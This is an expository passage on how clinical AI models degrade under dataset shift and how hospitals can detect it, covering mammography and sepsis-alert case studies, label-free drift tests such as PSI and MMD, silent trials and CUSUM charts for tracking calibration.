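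The system then ran at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without influencing any woman's care. The researchers had set its threshold using images from about 2016. At the two screening services involved, it recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Yet its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the old images. The live run included only 73 cancers, enough to reveal a large decline in AUROC but possibly not a small one.

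The recall rate can double while the ranking stays the same. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the threshold flags the top 6%, and a new scanner raises every score by 0.38 standard deviations, whether or not the woman has cancer. The same threshold now flags 12%, but the AUROC does not change because the scores are still in the same order. Alert thresholds are usually far out in the tail of the distribution, where a small shift moves many people across the threshold.

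Raising the threshold brought the recall rates down to 6.7% and 10.0%. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, whose recall rate was by then 4.7% at both services. One service just met the target and the other missed it by 3.3 points. Scanners were only one of the likely causes. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of cases varied from week to week.

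Differences in equipment are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found that image-processing software, settings and radiation dose varied. It did not measure the effect of these differences on any AI system.

### A new hospital or a new group of users

Moving a model to another site can change the patients, staff habits and equipment all at once. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. Average results across many sites are also a poor guide to results at a new one. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of death from COVID-19 tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Overall, deaths came to 65% of the number predicted, but the plausible range for any one new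 group ran from 23% to 189%, so the model might overstate the risk fourfold or understate it by almost half.

New users can change a model's output even in the same kind of clinic. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, also described by Van Calster and colleagues, the share recorded as taking hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. Clinicians who reported high rates had asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians disagreed on what counted as hormonal therapy. A model with this input could give the same woman different scores depending on which clinician entered her data.

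### Did the sepsis model fail in the first COVID-19 wave?

A new disease can disrupt a model in ways its training data do not cover. Finlayson and colleagues recount that Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the United States, relied too heavily on the season and missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. In 2020, by contrast, Epic's sepsis model produced far more alerts than nurses could handle.

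*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of the model in four health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day. It aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Time from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
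|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The University of Michigan switched off its alerts that April, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported too many alerts.

Part of the rise in the last column can be explained without a fault in the model. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the missing 3,500 patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would come from the remaining 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. Cancellations could therefore explain most of the change in the first two weeks, but they could not raise the number of alerts. Between the second week and the fifth, the number of patients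 fell by 5% and alerts rose by 44%, so the patients, or what staff recorded about them, must have changed.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the Michigan alerts "spurious" and attributes them to the weakened link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care, and that they did not check whether the alerts were correct. Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's committee on clinical AI and co-wrote both papers, gave both explanations in Piatek's account. Because the model relied on antibiotic orders, its scores would also have risen if doctors gave COVID-19 patients antibiotics as a precaution.

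The alert counts alone don't show whether sepsis became more common or the model drifted. To find out, reviewers would have to check a sample of alerts from before and during the surge and compare the positive predictive value (PPV). A steady PPV would suggest a real rise in sepsis, while a falling one would suggest drift. Even then, the answer would depend on the definition of sepsis, because a patient whose organs are failing from COVID-19 has sepsis in the broad sense but not the bacterial kind that most hospitals' sepsis procedures are designed to treat. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the surge was a model failure. The pause was reasonable either way, since nurses could not act on that many alerts even if they were correct.

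### Subgroups behind a stable average

A model's overall performance can stay level while its performance for a small group gets much worse. For example, if women make up 9% of patients, and accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for women and rises by 2 for men, overall accuracy is almost unchanged.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals, where about 9% of surgical patients were women. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models for ten years. They left one set of models unchanged and updated the other whenever calibration worsened for all patients combined.

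In the frozen pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Updating the model kept overall calibration steady and improved accuracy in both groups, but the gap between them remained. A hospital monitoring only the updated model's overall calibration would not have seen that gap.

The differences between men and women depended on the measure. The pneumonia model was more accurate for women from the start, mainly because it gave them fewer false alarms, but it also missed a larger share of their pneumonias. Over the decade, the accuracy gap widened in all three frozen models. Updating the models brought the accuracy gap back to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. The frozen pneumonia model became fairer as measured by the gap in calibration, but only because calibration got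 worse for men and stayed the same for women.

Such changes are also hard to detect in small groups. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison in breast screening needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their live run had 9,266 examinations in total.

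## Can harmful drift be detected before outcomes are known?

Researchers found all of those changes by comparing predictions with what later happened to patients. A hospital running a model today has to wait at least 30 days to check a 30-day readmission score. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes credit models that predict default over 12 months, so banks have to wait a year to check those predictions.

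Other outcomes become known only if somebody pays for them, for example by having radiologists reread X-rays. Software can extract labels from radiologists' reports more cheaply, but Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues warn in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) that drift may also make those labels less accurate. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that institutions often learn the outcome only for people selected by an earlier decision. In breast screening, for example, women usually have a biopsy only if they are recalled for further tests.

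Label-free monitoring uses the model's inputs and outputs, which the hospital has immediately. It can show fairly quickly that something has changed, but establishing whether the change is harmful is much harder.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is the banks' usual tool. An analyst sorts a variable such as age into bins and compares each bin's share of the training data, q, with its share of recent data, p:

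PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The following example uses an invented hospital whose patients have become older.

| Age | Share in training, q | Share now, p | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 30% | 15% | 0.104 |
| 40–64 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| 65 and over | 30% | 50% | 0.102 |
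| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.213 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. This hospital has therefore seen a small change, although half its patients are now over 65. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2, which would make the same figure significant. Neither cut-off is based on how well a particular model works.

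The PSI cut-offs also don't allow for sample size. With ten equal bins and only 100 recent patients, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.1 more than a third of the time. In large samples, ordinary significance tests can flag very small changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, with 100,000 records at each date, the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, is 0.15%, so the test detects drift even though the PSI is only 0.0001.

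The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty at one date and occupied at the other, as when a hospital starts admitting a group absent from the training data. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap between the two distributions as a figure that is easier to explain. In the age example, the overlap is 15% + 35% + 30%, or 80%.

### Comparing whole batches of inputs

A stability index for each variable can miss a change in how variables combine. The share of older patients and the share with low blood pressure might both stay constant while the two groups come to overlap much more. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables at once. It begins with a measure of how similar two cases, x and x′, are:

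k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² ÷ σ)

This equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that σ controls. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set σ to the median distance between cases. Then

MMD² = average k between two old cases + average k between two new cases − 2 × average k between an old case and a new one

If similarity averages 0.60 within each batch and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.10. To test whether chance could produce that figure, software pools the cases, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates MMD², repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give an MMD² at least as large as the original.

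Tests of this kind lose power when each case contains many numbers, and even a small X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000. Analysts therefore compress the images first. They can use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the original, or they can use the deployed model's own outputs as the summary.

### Black-box shift detection

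Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia model in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The model is frozen, so its inputs must have changed. Black-box shift detection formalises this reasoning by running a two-sample test on the model's old and new outputs, which requires no access to its internals.

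The mathematics assumes pure label shift, so sensitivity and specificity stay constant, and

alert rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

If a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and it alerts more often for sick patients than for healthy ones, its alert rate changes only when prevalence does. The new prevalence can then be calculated from the new alert rate. For example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, a rise in alerts from 6.5% to 12.5% of patients means that prevalence has risen from 2% to 10%.

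However, a new scanner that lowered specificity to about 89% would produce the same rise in alerts with no extra disease. The alert rate alone can't show whether an epidemic or an equipment problem caused the rise, and the recall rates in the London mammography test show that an equipment problem is a realistic possibility. Lipton and colleagues accept that the task is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

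Tests on a trained classifier's outputs detect change well even when label shift is the wrong assumption. They performed best overall when Rabanser and colleagues introduced artificial shifts into two standard sets of small images. But the outputs summarize the inputs and lose information, so these tests would miss one kind of patient replacing another if both got the same scores.

### COVID-19 in 239,235 chest X-rays

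Kore and colleagues applied these methods to 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from 78,542 patients of a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A neural network classified each image for 14 findings. The researchers tracked the network's average AUROC and ran MMD tests on an autoencoder's summary of the images, on the network's outputs, and on both together.

For the pandemic, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier 30-day period, leaving 30 days between the two. AUROC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived. The combined image-and-output test detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Some delay is built into the design because each comparison needs a month of images, or longer when few patients come in.

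The stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model handled the new disease well. It was scored against labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings labelled. The model could have recognised cloudy lungs as accurately as before without being able to identify COVID-19 as the cause. Averaging may also have hidden some changes. When the researchers raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the aggregate measures changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more.

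They then created artificial shifts by replacing part of a batch of 4,000 images with images from a single group. The combined test could detect the shift when 5% of the batch was replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35. For inpatients, or patients aged 65 and over, about 30% had to be replaced.

Patients aged 18 to 35 made up 6% of the population, so a 5% replacement took them to about 11%. Those over 65 went from 62% to about 73%. The PSI for these two age splits would be 0.03 and 0.06, so both detectable shifts fall in the range that banks treat as no substantial change. The test detected extra inpatients (57% of patients) more readily than extra outpatients (19%), so an increase in a rarer group was not always easier to detect. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern, but they point out that a detector of this kind may serve some groups of patients worse than others.

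Detection depended heavily on sample size. In the experiment that raised the share of men, batches of 500 images never gave a p-value below 0.1. With 4,000 images, the p-value fell below 0.05 when 40% of the images were replaced, which would raise the share of men from 50% to 70%. A large provider might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months.

### Do unlabelled shifts track performance?

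In Ontario, the test detected a shift but average performance held steady. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where inputs and performance changed together. The data were 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a public database of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center records.

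The inputs were each patient's demographics and broad groups of diagnosis and procedure codes. The researchers calculated how much the inputs differed between each pair of years, then sorted the years into two clusters without using outcomes. Separately, they trained models on each year's records to predict death in hospital and tested every model on all 12 years.

The input data fell into two periods, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. Model performance split at almost the same point, and models generally did better on years from the period they were trained on. The likely cause is the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes, which was still detectable in the data after the researchers mapped both systems onto shared categories. The death rate stayed stable across both periods.

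A Fisher exact test, which checks whether two groupings agree more than expected by chance, gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 for all six performance measures of one type of model. Results for the second type were similar, except that sensitivity had a p-value of 0.08 under one clustering method.

The evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest. With only 12 years, two groupings that each split the years once near the middle and disagree about a single year give a p-value of about 0.02, whatever caused the splits. The test also treats the years as independent, although neighbouring years resemble each other. In effect the study has one event, which any hospital would have known about in advance. The database also disguises dates, so a record's assigned year may be off by one, although an analysis in three-year groups led to the same conclusions. The part of the study that identified concept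 shift used recorded deaths, so a hospital could not have run it before outcomes were known.

The study shows that a large change visible in the inputs can coincide with a loss of performance, but it can't show how often a detected shift is harmful.

### Harmless shifts

A change in the mix of patients can be harmful or harmless, depending on where the model makes its mistakes. Suppose the model in the age example is accurate for 95% of the youngest patients, 90% of the middle group and 80% of the oldest. Its overall accuracy would fall from 88.5% to 85.8% as the share of older patients grew. If it were 90% accurate in every group, the same shift, with the same PSI of 0.213, would not change its overall accuracy.

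Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *When to Trust a PFN*. A covariate shift changes accuracy only by moving cases into or out of the region where the model is wrong, but input monitors respond to movement anywhere, so no such monitor can track harm perfectly.

Their own monitor, CALD, is meant to come closer to detecting harmful drift. It works with a type of neural network that makes predictions from a table of examples without separate training for each task. CALD briefly retrains the network's last layers to stay correct on a set of old cases with known outcomes while contradicting the network's earlier predictions on the new cases. These aims conflict if the new cases resemble the old ones, and errors on the old cases stay high. If the new cases are different, the network can achieve both aims, so an unusually low error on the old cases triggers the alarm.

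The researchers compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 shifts, 7 of them harmful. For four of the shifts, the table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm. Each detector's threshold allowed 5% false alarms on unshifted data.

| Shift and its effect on accuracy | MMD | Black-box test | CALD, network 1 | CALD, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data, up 9.4 points | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
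| Readmission of diabetic patients, up 2.3 points | 100% | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| Tumours on tissue slides, down 8.9 points | 100% | 94% | 19% | 100% |
| Heart disease, down 15.6 points | 100% | 81% | 71% | 71% |

MMD raised an alarm every time, including for two shifts that made the model more accurate. CALD raised no alarm for the first of these but almost always raised one for the second. On the tumour slides, CALD's success depended on the network. The comparison is somewhat biased in CALD's favour, because the researchers chose one of its settings using data they knew had shifted. However, they report that a fixed setting did about as well on average.

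An earlier method from the same group, D3M, produces many slight variants of a model's last layer and measures the largest disagreement between any variant and the original. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested it on a model that predicts death within 14 days among patients in general internal medicine. They trained the model on data from before 2018. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M gave few false alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell, and D3M and the competing detectors all detected it.

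That is the most encouraging clinical result so far, but small samples remain a problem. On a heart disease dataset, D3M detected a harmful shift 38% of the time from 10 cases, 25% from 20 and 69% from 50. The standard deviation at 50 cases was 33 percentage points, so results could vary greatly between runs.

### Estimating performance without labels

Another approach, importance weighting, estimates current accuracy directly. It takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to the kinds of patient that have become more common. The 85.8% figure in the age example is this kind of estimate, because it combines the old accuracy in each age group with the new age distribution.

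Other methods use the model's own confidence. If 100 alerts have an average predicted risk of 30%, and the model is well calibrated, about 30 of them should be correct. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence separately for each class before estimating performance. They report accurate estimates on medical images from different equipment. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes methods that use only the model's outputs, because a shift can amplify the model's biases, which then distort the estimate. It combines those outputs with those of a second, general-purpose model.

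In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model, an error model, to predict the deployed model's errors. The error model can estimate the size of errors poorly as long as it picks out the cases with the largest ones. But they acknowledge that without labels, nobody can be sure the error model still works after a shift.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these estimates commonly depend on P(y | x), the risk for a given set of inputs, staying the same. Suppose a new treatment changes the course of disease in older patients, and the model's accuracy for them falls from 80% to 70%. Its real overall accuracy is now 80.8%, but importance weighting still gives 85.8%.

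Without outcome data, no method can detect pure concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not. For example, two hospitals might have identical patients and use the same model, but one has adopted a treatment that halves the death rate. A monitor that uses only the model's inputs and outputs receives the same data from both hospitals, so it cannot distinguish them. EuroSCORE overpredicted deaths partly because surgery and aftercare had improved, and if the patients had stayed the same, no test on their records before surgery would have revealed the error. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that the problem has no definite solution unless the analyst assumes what kind of shift has occurred.

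Even a few labels help a great deal. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small labelled sample with many unlabelled cases. Suppose a second model estimates an error rate of 8% across 10,000 recent cases. In 200 of those cases with known outcomes, the true error rate is 3 points higher than the second model estimated for them, so the corrected figure is 11%. Because the labels are recent, the correction includes any concept shift. The method also guarantees a limit on false alarms without assuming a particular kind of shift.

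### Repeated tests, seasons and reference windows

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a week, will give between two and three false alarms a year on average even if nothing changes. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Testing many variables also increases the number of false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 inputs each p-value must fall below 0.001 instead of 0.05, which makes real changes harder to detect. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for multiple comparisons, so a single dip below 0.05 in a long series is weaker evidence of change than it appears.

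Sequential methods handle repeated testing better. A test martingale is a running measure of evidence against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts at 1 and tends to grow only if new data look unusual. If nothing has changed, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a recent version by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild covariate shift, so it reacts mainly to harmful changes. Control charts also allow repeated testing once outcomes arrive.

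Seasonal change can set off an alarm that is correct but useless. A respiratory ward in January will differs from the same ward in August, so January is better compared with earlier Januaries. A hospital without several years of data could compare itself with similar hospitals. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* ranks each English practice's prescribing against that of its peers, which largely removes any seasonal pattern they share. In AI monitoring, this method would also hide any change that affects every hospital at once, such as a vendor's software update.

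*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes monitoring over time as a comparison between a recent window and a reference distribution. The choice of reference determines which changes the monitor can detect. Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises by one percentage point a month, from 30% in the training data to 50%. The population stability index never exceeds about 0.0005 when each month is compared with the previous one, but it eventually reaches 0.17 when compared with the training data. A rolling reference therefore misses slow drift, while a fixed one keeps raising alarms about an old change that staff have already investigated, so it is sensible to run both.

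The recent window needs to contain enough cases but still be short enough to be useful. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, which tests a monitoring pipeline from Toronto, uses 14 days, close to the average hospital stay. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally improved detection in satellite images, though the gain varied by method. Probably no single length works well everywhere, but a hospital can test its own choice by adding artificial shifts to old records.

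### What an alarm justifies

Once staff have ruled out a broken data feed, a label-free alarm usually justifies re-evaluating the model on labelled data. Kore and colleagues recommend using alarms this way because the hospital then pays for expert labels only when it has a reason to. *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting* describes a similar system for forecasting electricity demand. The system records an alarm on the input data as a shift, and treats performance as impaired only if forecasting errors confirm it.

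Rabanser and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones, and suggest that an expert first label the cases it most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model does badly on these, the shift may be harmful. Estimating overall performance still requires a random sample. If 100 randomly chosen recent alerts have a positive predictive value of 47%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is enough to rule out a fall to 20%.

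The labelled sample must match the current patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. If the model is 92% accurate for men and 80% for women, and the hospital's patients become 90% women, the monthly check would still give an accuracy of about 91%, although the true figure would have fallen to about 81%. A drift alarm would be useful here even though the hospital already has labels, because it would show that the sampling plan is out of date.

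A small p-value alone is a poor reason to withdraw a model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that a statistically significant change in measured performance may be too small to matter clinically, and a change in the inputs is even weaker evidence. Routine checks against labelled data are still needed when there is no alarm, because concept shift can severely degrade a model's performance without triggering one.

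## How is performance tracked once outcomes arrive?

Once outcomes arrive, a hospital can detect the concept shift that label-free monitoring misses. It still has to decide which measure to follow, what value to expect, and how far the measure may move before someone investigates. Without this monitoring, the first warning usually comes from staff. Davis, Embí and Matheny (*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, 2024) write that model maintenance has long relied on users' complaints by default, which can put patients at risk until somebody notices the wrong predictions.

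### Which measure to follow

The right measure depends on what people do with the score.

| Measure | Most useful when | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Staff use the score to put patients in order | A change that raises or lowers every risk together |
| Calibration | Someone acts on the risk itself, or compares hospitals | Errors that cancel out across patients |
| PPV | Each alert costs staff time | Patients with the condition who never trigger an alert |
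| Alert volume | Staff can handle only so many alerts | Whether the alerts are correct |
| Subgroup results | The score affects who gets care | Real changes in groups too small to measure |

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* follows two models in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The hospital used one of them, the readmission score LACE+, to judge its own quality of care, so *Open questions and research gaps* tracks the monthly ratio of observed to expected readmissions. The ratio showed no clear trend at first but may have declined in the last year. A decline could mean either that the hospital was preventing more readmissions or that the score had begun to overpredict, and the ratio alone can't distinguish between the two.

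The other model, VSAIL, estimates the risk that a patient will consider or attempt suicide within 30 days. Clinics need to know how many flagged patients they must screen to find one true case, which is 1 divided by the PPV. The monthly median of this number was 19 in the first year, then jumped to 136 in February 2021 because Vanderbilt had begun running the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group, the median was still 22.

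A single ratio can also hide errors. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 5% for half the patients and 15% for the other half, but the true risk is 10% for everyone. The expected and observed totals would match, but the calibration slope, which *Perioperative risk scores* explains, would reveal the problem. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Here the slope would be 0, because patients with higher predicted risk are not at higher risk.

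### Counting patients or counting predictions

Epic's sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so its measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) compares two ways of counting cases, using 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of these hospitalisations (3.3%). The hospitals ran the model's second version without local training, and clinicians did not see the scores.

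| Unit of analysis | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The per-patient analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. For each hour of a stay, the per-prediction analysis compared the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began within the next eight.

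Suppose a patient scores above the alert threshold at every hourly check for 30 hours and then develops sepsis. Evaluating each prediction separately counts the last 8 checks as correct and the first 22 as false alarms, whereas evaluating per patient counts one success and discards the false alarms.

Length of stay widens the gap because patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, which gave most of them little time to trigger a false alert. Many had also gone home before the later hourly checks, and those who remained were probably sicker and harder to rank. Part of the fall from 0.86 to 0.62 may come from this change in which patients are counted.

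The gap is sometimes smaller. When Wong and colleagues tested locally trained versions at four health systems, individual predictions had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85, with a 12-hour window. But the Boston hospitals' PPV of 4% better reflects what a nurse would experience on the ward, where each alert needs a response. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been correct.

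A hospital should fix the unit, the time window and the silencing rule before monitoring starts. If an analyst switched from counting patients to counting predictions halfway through the year, the chart would falsely show a collapse in performance.

Performance also differed by age, which the overall figure did not show. Among patients over 69, the per-patient AUROC was 0.75, and 32% of those without sepsis triggered an alert. Among patients under 34, the AUROC was 0.87 and fewer than 1% of those without sepsis triggered an alert, but the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its figures are less certain.

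### Setting the baseline with a silent trial

Monitoring needs a baseline, and tests on stored records often give one that is too optimistic. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a silent trial at Stanford, in which twelve models ran on live data but clinicians didn't see their output. When a doctor ordered a blood test, the models predicted whether the result would be abnormal. The system stored each prediction, and a scheduled program later paired it with the result.

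All 12 models had a lower AUROC in the five-week trial than on stored records. The drop averaged about 0.05 and ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium. Corbin and colleagues suggest that it came from drift after the stored records ended in 2021 and, as with the Michigan infection model, from differences between the research database and the live data. Abnormal sodium results also rose from 12% to 17% of tests.

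The silent trial's AUROC of 0.71 is a fairer baseline for monitoring Stanford's sodium model than the old figure of 0.79, which would have made performance appear to decline on the first day. Cloud computing for the trial cost less than $300, although the staff needed to build and run the system cost far more. The trial ran for five weeks in winter, too short a period to reveal seasonal patterns, so a longer trial is better where delay does no harm. A silent trial also records outcomes that the model hasn't influenced, an advantage that ends once clinicians see the scores.

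### A CUSUM chart, week by week

Once a hospital has a baseline, it needs a rule for telling real change from ordinary variation. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until their total is too large to dismiss as chance. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes its frequent use in monitoring surgeons.

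1. The expected value is the sum of the predicted risks for the week's patients. For 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% each, it is 10 events.
2. The allowance, K, is half the smallest increase worth detecting quickly. If four extra events a week would matter, K is 2.
3. The running sum, S, starts at zero. Each week the hospital adds the observed events and subtracts the expected events and the allowance. If the result is negative, the sum goes back to zero:

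   S_t = max(0, S_t−1 + observed − expected − K)

4. The alarm limit, H, is the value that the running sum must exceed to raise an alarm.

Here is an invented series with K = 2 and H = 8.

| Week | Expected | Observed | Observed − expected − 2 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | +3 | 4 |
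| 6 | 12 | 16 | +2 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 12 | +1 | 7 |
| 8 | 10 | 15 | +3 | 10 (alarm) |

No single week's count is unusual. With 10 events expected among 100 patients, the standard deviation is 3, so even 15 events could easily be due to chance. Five weeks in a row above expectation are harder to explain by chance.

The allowance stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and resetting at zero stops a period with fewer events than expected from hiding a later problem. This chart detects only underprediction. To detect overprediction, such as EuroSCORE's, the hospital runs a second sum that adds expected events and subtracts observed ones.

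A higher alarm limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The next table shows this for a hypothetical 100 patients a week with a predicted risk of 10%. Their true risk either stays at 10%, so any alarm is false, or rises to 14%.

| Alarm limit, H | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 8 | About 3 years | 5 weeks |
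| 12 | About 16 years | 7 weeks |

Each increase of 4 in the limit adds about two weeks of delay but makes false alarms at least five times rarer. A hospital running 50 models would probably prefer a limit of 12, because with a limit of 8 it would get a false alarm about every three weeks.

A fixed limit works well only if the weeks are similar. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) recalculate the limit at each step. Their software simulates thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the current predictions are correct, then sets the limit to keep the chance of a false alarm constant.

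Their chart also weighs each outcome by how surprising it is. The user chooses a change to look for, such as a doubling of the odds. If p is the predicted risk and g is the risk after that change, an event adds ln(g ÷ p) to the running sum, and a non-event adds ln[(1 − g) ÷ (1 − p)]. At a predicted risk of 10%, doubling the odds raises the risk to 18.2%, so an event adds 0.60 and a non-event subtracts 0.10. At 50%, an event adds 0.29 and a non-event subtracts 0.41. The user can also look for predictions that are too extreme or too modest, which a chart of weekly totals would miss.

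In simulations with a false-alarm chance of 1 in 200 per step, the chart ran for an average of 205 to 234 steps before a false alarm. When the odds doubled, it raised an alarm after an average of 37 steps with one prediction per step, and 20 steps with three. A hospital should expect longer delays, because the chart was set to detect exactly the change that the researchers simulated, and because the predicted risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, whereas most patients' risks of a rare outcome are close to zero.

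### Windows that adjust their own length

CUSUM charts work best when the user knows roughly what size of change to look for. Another approach measures calibration over a window of recent patients and checks whether it is getting worse. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system for COVID-19 patients in New York that used the latest 2,000 patients and moved the window forward 500 at a time. With regular updates, the models stayed well calibrated through successive waves. But each window shared three-quarters of its patients with the previous one, so the first check after an abrupt change would understate its effect.

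A detector from 2020 does not need a fixed window length. It maintains a calibration curve that converts each predicted risk into the risk recently observed, and it adjusts the curve slightly after every outcome. It records the gap between each prediction and the curve as an error. If the model predicts 10% and the curve gives 13%, the error is three percentage points. Davis and colleagues later ran the detector on their models of death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery in VA hospitals.

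An algorithm called Adwin, short for adaptive windowing, stores these errors in a window that grows while calibration is stable. It splits the window at many different points and compares the older errors with the newer ones. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older data. The remaining cases, which in simulations came mostly from after the change had begun, can then be used to update the model.

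The method needs only predictions and outcomes. Davis and colleagues used it with random forests, although Franck and colleagues describe it as limited to logistic regression. Only the calibration curve is logistic, and the detector assumes that a curve of that shape describes the miscalibration reasonably well. It also needs enough outcomes to keep the curve current.

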